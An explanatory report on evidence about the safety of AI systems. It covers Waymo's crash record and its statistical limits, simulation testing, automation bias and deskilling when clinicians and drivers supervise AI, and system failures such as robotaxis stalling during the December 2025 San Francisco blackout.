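The rule of three gives a rough idea of what 271.3 million miles could prove. At the IIHS human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo had none, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. With one, the bound would be about 1.7, still below the human rate. With two, it would be 2.3, and the record could not rule out a rate as high as the human one. A difference of one or two crashes therefore determines whether Waymo has shown that it prevents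 deaths. The comparison is also approximate, because Waymo now drives in more places than IIHS studied.

Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, because the same kinds of crash often cause both. But this is an inference about how crashes work, and it could be wrong if a rare software fault caused only fatal crashes.

### The critics and Waymo's replies

Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that human drivers are too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agreed that beating it does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo replies that the average represents the driving its cars replace, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people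 driving newer cars, which have better safety features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than that group. This answers part of the objection, but there is less evidence on how Waymo compares with sober drivers in new cars, which would be a higher standard.

Another complaint is that many of the cars are empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all driverless operators. Someone was injured in 66% of comparable human crashes and only 28% of driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was carrying passengers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they occur. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes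 that deploy airbags also fell by 82%. Empty cars make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they cannot explain most of the reduction.

Empty trips also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warned that this could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. Based on Waymo's figures, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced.

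Analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times said that Waymo's cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. Quartz reported that critics wanted more independent evaluations. Waymo publishes its crash list, mileage by area and benchmark data so that others can repeat the analysis. The IIHS study is independent, but it had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures because no federal rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive.

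### How far the record extends

The results apply only to surface streets. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers were on interstates and freeways, where speeds are higher and stopping is more dangerous. Waymo says it will report freeway crash rates separately when it has enough freeway miles. Its five cities also get little snow.

Waymo's record also combines crashes from every version of its software, and a new version may have faults that the old one lacked. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem earlier about bug fixes. Evidence from before a fix counts only to the extent that the fix introduced nothing worse, and the main way to find out is a long run without failures.

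Waymo replies that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part, and that it tests each version before release. Researchers have long pooled data this way, for example in studies of automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Waymo (2026) also reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, which shortens the time needed to gather evidence on a single version. If the whole fleet ran one version with no serious-injury crash, about four weeks of driving would be enough, by the rule of three, to show that the version was no worse than the human benchmark. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about eight months without one. A company that releases major updates more often than every eight months will never have direct proof about deaths for the version on the road.

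A record from one city is only partial evidence about another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimates insurance risk using a statistical model built from 648 Waymo crashes in four urban areas. The model based 12% to 46% of each city's estimated crash rate on that city's own record and the rest on the combined data. Combining cities gave much better predictions than treating each one alone. But Jang estimated that it would take data from about twelve cities to show whether a learned measure of similarity between cities improves the predictions further. An insurer setting a price for a new city can therefore use Waymo's record as a starting point, with a wide margin of error.

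Waymo's record is even weaker evidence about other companies. General Motors' Cruise had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS study that a reasonable person might have reported, but it did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. It stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A regulator who judged all autonomous vehicles by their best operator would have been wrong about Cruise and Uber. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data collection was too poor to monitor a large expansion.

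Crash counts also leave out harm that occurs without a collision. If a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, Waymo's figures do not include the death. They also omit traffic jams like those that followed when Waymo's cars stopped during a blackout in San Francisco. Waymo says it counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. It excludes crashes in which its car touched nothing, even if the car may have contributed. Police data exclude such vehicles too, so this keeps the comparison with human drivers fair. But a fire service worried about blocked streets needs a record of delays and obstructions, and there is no ready benchmark for how often human drivers cause them.

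### What simulation adds

Developers use simulation to reach events that road driving rarely produces. A scenario test puts the software in a particular situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and repeats it with different speeds and distances. The link between these tests and a crash rate is a sum over situations:

crashes per mile = Σ (times situation i occurs per mile) × (chance of a crash in situation i)

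Engineers use scenario tests to estimate the chance of a crash in each situation, but they need other sources to estimate how often each situation occurs. The overall crash estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody thought of.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the view that Waymo's cars would prevent many deaths of familiar kinds, which its road record is too short to show directly. The method assumes that the reconstructions are accurate and that other road users would have behaved as simulated. It also starts from crashes that people had, so it cannot reveal a crash that only software would cause.

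Other simulators generate ordinary traffic and let dangerous situations arise by themselves. *TeraSim* (2025) used this approach to test the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the simulated car crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the software the exact location of every object, so the test left out errors in recognising objects. The result is useful for finding faults, but a crash rate this high can be measured in relatively few miles. To show a death rate no higher than the human one, a developer would still need hundreds of millions of simulated miles without a death. Computers can simulate that many miles, but the simulator would also have to produce extremely rare combinations of events about as often as they occur on real roads.

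Butler and Finelli considered faster testing in 1993. It helps most when a system makes decisions infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, software that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing to reach their target, while flight control software that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. They argued that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and the program that decides whether each result was correct, can be trusted. Engineers can check a simulator against real driving for minor collisions, which are common enough to compare, but they have few real fatal crashes to check it against.

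## Human supervision and why it misses errors

Tests and operating records can miss errors, so most services also rely on a person to catch them. For example, a radiologist checks what the software marked, or a driver watches the road while the car steers. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI in high-risk uses such as healthcare. A hospital can add a human check without understanding how a model works, and a doctor may notice something that the training data lacked.

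Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the main weakness of human supervision in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave that operator to handle whatever they could not automate, including the automation's own failures. The operator must then step in when something unusual happens, using skills they have rarely practiced. In the meantime, the operator has to judge the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

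A radiologist is better placed to catch errors than Bainbridge's operators, because the image stays on the screen and nobody has to act within seconds. The share of errors that reviewers catch varies widely between services, and it matters as much as the quality of the model.

### The arithmetic of a human check

If a reviewer sees every output before it takes effect, the errors that get through are:

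harmful errors = AI error rate × chance that the reviewer misses an AI error

In a hypothetical hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year, a model that is wrong on 2% of them makes 2,000 errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of these errors misses 200, while one who catches 60% misses 800. If the developer cuts the model's error rate to 0.5%, it makes only 500 errors. But if the first reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, starts catching 60% of errors instead of 90%, they will still miss 200, as many as before the model improved.

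The second factor is the chance that the reviewer misses an error the AI has already made, which a hospital cannot work out from the reviewer's general accuracy. As with the two flow sensors in an infusion pump, multiplying the two general error rates works only if the person and the software fail independently, and they often find the same cases hard. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could not see that suggestion still gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time.

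Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If e is the AI's error rate, m the chance of missing an AI error and f the chance of spoiling a correct answer, then:

all errors = e × m + (1 − e) × f

If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer misses 10% of its errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers, the reviewer lets through errors in 0.2% of cases and adds errors in almost 1%. This assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they notice. A human check can therefore make a very accurate model worse. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors rejected the AI's recommendation 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. However, they accepted most of the AI's advice and corrected far more errors than they introduced.

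### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

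Written advice from a chatbot can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six diagnoses. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. Around 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

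Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI, so they cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Cusacovich and colleagues did make that comparison. Doctors who saw the AI's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, 17 percentage points more than those who could not see it. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

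People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A second doctor may therefore not catch an error if they can see the first doctor's answer.

An AI that misses a problem may mislead reviewers more than one that marks the wrong spot. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to interpret 60 examinations without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. When the AI marked something harmless, they were better at dismissing it than they had been without AI, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. When the AI marks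 nothing, readers have no particular spot to inspect and may assume there is nothing to find. The study was small and every reader worked without AI first, but remembering cases from the first round should have improved their results in the second.

Experience with a flawed system does not necessarily correct the bias. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 doctors an imaginary drug and 60 imaginary patients, half of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the doctors saw the outcome after every decision, they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and at the end they rated the drug as more effective for the first group. Because they treated fewer patients in the second group, they also collected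 less of the evidence that could have shown them the labels were wrong.

### Rare errors and frequent alarms

Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display where very little happens for no more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Breast screening is similar in some ways. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that a radiologist interprets hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer.

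The experiments on wrong advice are hard to apply to daily work because their AI was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. A reviewer who sees an error in every second case may become suspicious, and the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that incorrect advice lowered people's trust in a system. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct answers in a row has had no such warning and might catch fewer errors than the experiments suggest.

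Too many warnings cause a different problem, alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding properly to alarms because most of them are false. About 88% of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were false in the Michigan validation. A nurse who dismissed every alert would usually have been right, and investigating each one would have taken time from other patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, reports similar complaints about software that marks possible growths in the bowel. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting.

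Fixing one of these problems can worsen the other. Taib and colleagues recommended choosing alert thresholds with the danger of missed cancers in mind. A lower threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but produces more false marks, which readers may learn to ignore.

### Too little time to take over

A person who takes control of a running process needs to know what state it is in. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act at once can use only the little information at hand. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

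Cars with driver assistance often depend on a person in this position. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018 had an operator at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. At roughly 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in that time. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

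The investigators also blamed the operator's working conditions. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, did not supervise its operators effectively and had no adequate way to counter their growing complacency.

Ordinary drivers have less training in supervising automation than test operators do. In 2024, IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they kept drivers attentive, and 11 received its lowest rating. It also followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. In about 12,000 miles with the Autopilot assistance system on, the cars issued 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Warnings escalated less often after the first week, so the drivers had learned to respond to them. IIHS cautioned that better safeguards were needed to turn this response into more attentive driving. Driverless taxis don't need a driver to supervise them, but the remote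 staff who answer queries from the cars can become overloaded.

### Loss of skill

Skills deteriorate without practice, so a person who relies on a machine may become less able to work without it. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection at the end of 2021. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

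The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients also differed, but the result remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths, hardly changed. In a published reply to letters about the study, its lead researchers described the work as hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

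Unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no clear decline in detection after AI was removed. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with it, and after its removal. They found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7%, 31.5% and 30.0% of examinations. The odds of finding one after AI were 0.95 times the odds before it, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 1.11. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different growths, and improvement among the less experienced doctors over the two years could have hidden some loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better later performance among doctors who had trained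 with AI, but they studied only six.

The timing of the measurements may explain much of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark something may search less carefully on a day without it, but may recover the habit of searching carefully within weeks of losing the software for good. Deskilling would then be a smaller problem for a doctor's career than the Polish figures suggest. It would still matter to a hospital whose AI fails temporarily, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would be used to working with AI.

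### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The table also includes the trial's earlier detection figures, as given by Sánchez.

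| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round, after screening found nothing. They are a good test of supervision because they include the cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. If radiologists had read less carefully whenever the AI gave a low score, interval cancers should have become more common. They did not become more common, even though the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

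The trial does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. That met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which allowed an increase of up to 20%.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful reading:

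sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from additional cancers found at screening. Some of these would probably have been found at a later round, and treating them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, which is reassuring, but MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It also tested only one AI system in one national programme.

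The results of MASAI and the small NHS experiment can both be correct. Suppose, for example, that the AI marks 90 out of 100 cancers and radiologists act on 77 of them. Of the ten it misses, automation bias leads them to find four instead of the seven they would have found alone, roughly the drop that Taib and colleagues measured. They still find 81 cancers in total, compared with about 74 for two radiologists without AI.

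### What makes a check work

The radiologists in MASAI examined every mammogram themselves, rather than watching a machine work and waiting for it to fail. The software marked areas for closer inspection and identified which examinations needed a second reader. Sánchez suggests another reason why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked spot quickly, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently could not tell when to trust it, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

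Reviewers are more independent of the AI if they reach a judgement before seeing its answer. In a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send the examination to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. Independent review takes more staff time. According to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, an NHS study that used AI as one of two readers found more invasive cancers, but a third expert had to settle disagreements more often.

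Explanations are a less dependable safeguard. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 80% of the time if it gave a ranked list of diagnoses and 30% if it gave its reasoning. But they followed a wrong diagnosis given without explanation only 31% of the time, so the reasoning did little to help them catch errors. Part of the reasoning's advantage came from the AI being right more often when it reasoned step by step.

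Specific warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, put deliberate errors in half of the AI's diagnoses. Doctors who saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the diagnoses. The ratings came from three other language models, so they would help less with an error that all the models share. The wording of a warning can also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that, in a simple image-sorting task, people told the AI was "20% wrong" copied fewer of its mistakes than people told it was "80% correct".

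A hospital can test its reviewers by giving them past cases in which the AI was wrong and counting how many errors they catch. Bainbridge warned against adding failures to a live system, because operators would stop trusting it, so such tests belong in separate sessions. In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Bainbridge had suggested something similar for plant operators, and observed that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because it gives people the least practice.

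### Responsibility without control

Supervision exists in name only when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. The reviewer's signature adds little safety but still leaves someone to blame. Bainbridge described such work as "very boring but very responsible". The risk of blame can also discourage the disagreement that supervision is supposed to provide. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that a doctor who overrules an AI may have to defend that decision if it turns out badly, and so could find it safer to agree. Sánchez adds that a doctor might face legal liability either for following wrong advice or for rejecting good advice.

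Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Unlike some supervisors, the operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But only Uber could have restored the second crew member or monitored its operators' behavior over months of uneventful driving.

Some failures are invisible even to a reviewer who does everything right. When Epic's first sepsis model missed cases in Michigan, for example, it produced no alert for a nurse to question. Nurses and doctors see patients one at a time, so they could not have worked out at the bedside how many cases the model missed. The hospital was able to count them because it had the records of all its patients.

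## Failures between parts that each work as designed

A service can also fail because of the way its parts affect one another, even when none of them has broken down. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this idea well known in *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book about nuclear plants and other high-risk technologies. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly reaches the others. A railway line is tightly coupled but fairly simple, since a stopped train soon delays the trains behind it and everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can be held a week later. Perrow added that safety devices can themselves cause such accidents, because they are extra parts.

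The main objection to Perrow's theory is that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades without a catastrophe. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, and credited their safety records largely to constant training and close attention to small problems. The theory is also hard to test, because its defenders can reply that the accident has not happened yet. Complexity and tight coupling are probably more useful as signs of where to look for risks than as proof that an accident will happen.

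### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis rely on remote assistance agents for advice in uncertain situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these agents neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. They reply to requests from a car, and its software determines whether to use the advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that replies take seconds on average and that the software resolves most requests before an agent answers.

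On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage became significant at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, when some 130,000 customers were without power, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait at the junction for the reply.

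According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, its cars had no notable difficulty with unlit traffic lights in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and began parking cars or calling them back to depots. It had already started recalling some at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

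Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Those cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about 1.9 per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure therefore counts stops rather than cars. It also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers, so it overstates how many stops were due to dark signals. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

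More than 96% of the 1,593 long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. However, the city documented at least four cases in which first responders moved a car.

City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show the effect on emergency services more clearly. Dispatchers sent an ambulance at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo car blocked its route. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 pm to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city did not report whether the delay harmed the patient. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called the hotline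 about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Meanwhile, the 911 centre received about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars. One public transport vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a stopped Waymo car.

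The city acknowledged that it could not fully distinguish the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The backlog also does not explain every incident, since firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, long before requests surged. But the city received 42 separate reports of problems with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, which suggests that clearing the streets took hours.

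### How a short queue becomes a long one

Remote assistance can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents, and each request takes an agent one minute. Together the agents can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If each car makes one request an hour, the agents receive 800, and waits are short.

Now suppose the traffic lights fail and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once requests arrive only as fast as the agents can answer them, which is 20 a minute. With 800 cars sharing 20 answers a minute, each car gets one answer every 40 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving and the rest waiting:

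time to clear a request = (cars ÷ answers per minute) − minutes of driving between requests

= (800 ÷ 20) − 5 = 35 minutes

At any moment, about 700 of the 800 cars are standing still. About 600 would have stopped within ten minutes of the lights failing.

Even with 40 agents, each request would still take 15 minutes, and the company would need more than 130 to answer every car promptly. Fleet size matters just as much. If only 100 cars shared the original 20 agents, the agents could keep up even if each car made a request after every five minutes of driving.

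Waymo had about 43 cars for each agent on duty, close to the 40 in the hypothetical fleet, but its agents serve several cities and it keeps its request rates confidential. The hypothetical fleet would make 1,200 long stops an hour, while Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops in 11 hours, so the real overload was either milder or much shorter.

Waiting cars can also trap each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in pictures from that evening were blocking others. If an agent answers the second car's request before the first car's, the second car still cannot move. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

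Other experts initially suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blamed a backlog of requests, which fits the slow replies it reported to the regulator. But outsiders cannot check how much of the delay came from the backlog, because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

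### When stopping is the wrong fallback

For one car at one dark signal, waiting is sensible. A wrong guess could cause a crash, while a pause of a few seconds barely delays other drivers. This assumes that an agent will answer soon and that traffic can get around the car. The blackout undermined both assumptions by increasing the number of questions sent to agents and filling the streets. Blocked streets were also more dangerous than usual, because the fire department received 58% more calls than its daily average. No single car's software had enough information to detect the whole problem, which depended on how many other cars were waiting and where.

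When a car cannot continue, it should reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The safety engineer Philip Koopman pointed out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the name is misleading, because the SAE standard requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option. Smith has argued for a stricter minimum. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, meaning that it still depends on a person to take over.

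Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says its trucks must remain safe even if no remote specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can keep driving and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. A slow reply is a different problem, because the connection may be working while the car waits. A time limit on waiting would help, though a car in a traffic jam may have nowhere to go.

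Pulling over can be dangerous too. A Cruise taxi was pulling over when it dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Koopman reconstructed the collision from investigators' reports. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over them and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull out of traffic. It dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (about 6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. It stopped early only because its software detected a slipping wheel, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

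Cruise is a less clear case of parts working as designed. A technical investigation that Cruise commissioned found no hardware or software failure. Yet the company recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that an update would have kept the car still. The software ran as written, but it misjudged the situation, and the pull-over manoeuvre then made the error far more harmful.

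*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, also by Koopman, argues that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging. In the blackout, waiting for remote confirmation blocked the streets. Koopman suspected that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to make its cars move aside quickly. This is plausible, though there is no direct evidence for it, and it shows how a fix for one hazard can create another. A single response to both situations will be wrong in one of them, because a car that has hit a person should stay still until somebody has checked underneath it, while a car at a dark signal should usually go when its turn comes.

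### Two ways to search for hazards

Engineers have methods for finding such problems before an accident. One of the most common is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines a system part by part. For each part, engineers list the ways it can fail and what would happen as a result. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the scores:

risk priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

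For example, a team might give a late reply to one car a severity of 2, a frequency of 3 and a detection score of 2. The product is 12 out of a possible 1,000, so the team would probably spend its time on something else.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that starts from the harm instead. It is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and Thomas (2020) divides it into four steps. For Waymo's service, the steps might go like this:

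1. Define the losses and hazards. A patient might die because driverless cars block an ambulance.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can give instructions to whom. Agents advise cars, managers decide whether the fleet runs, and city dispatchers can only ask Waymo for help.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, ask whether harm could follow if a controller gives an instruction, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
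4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. Managers might suspend the service too late because nothing alerts them to a sudden rise in requests.

Engineers who used both methods on Waymo's service before the blackout might have produced lists like these:

| Part of the service | Failure found with FMEA | Unsafe action found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Car | The camera misses a dark signal | The car waits in a traffic lane for several minutes |
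| Remote agents | An agent gives wrong advice | Agents reply too late because many cars ask at once |
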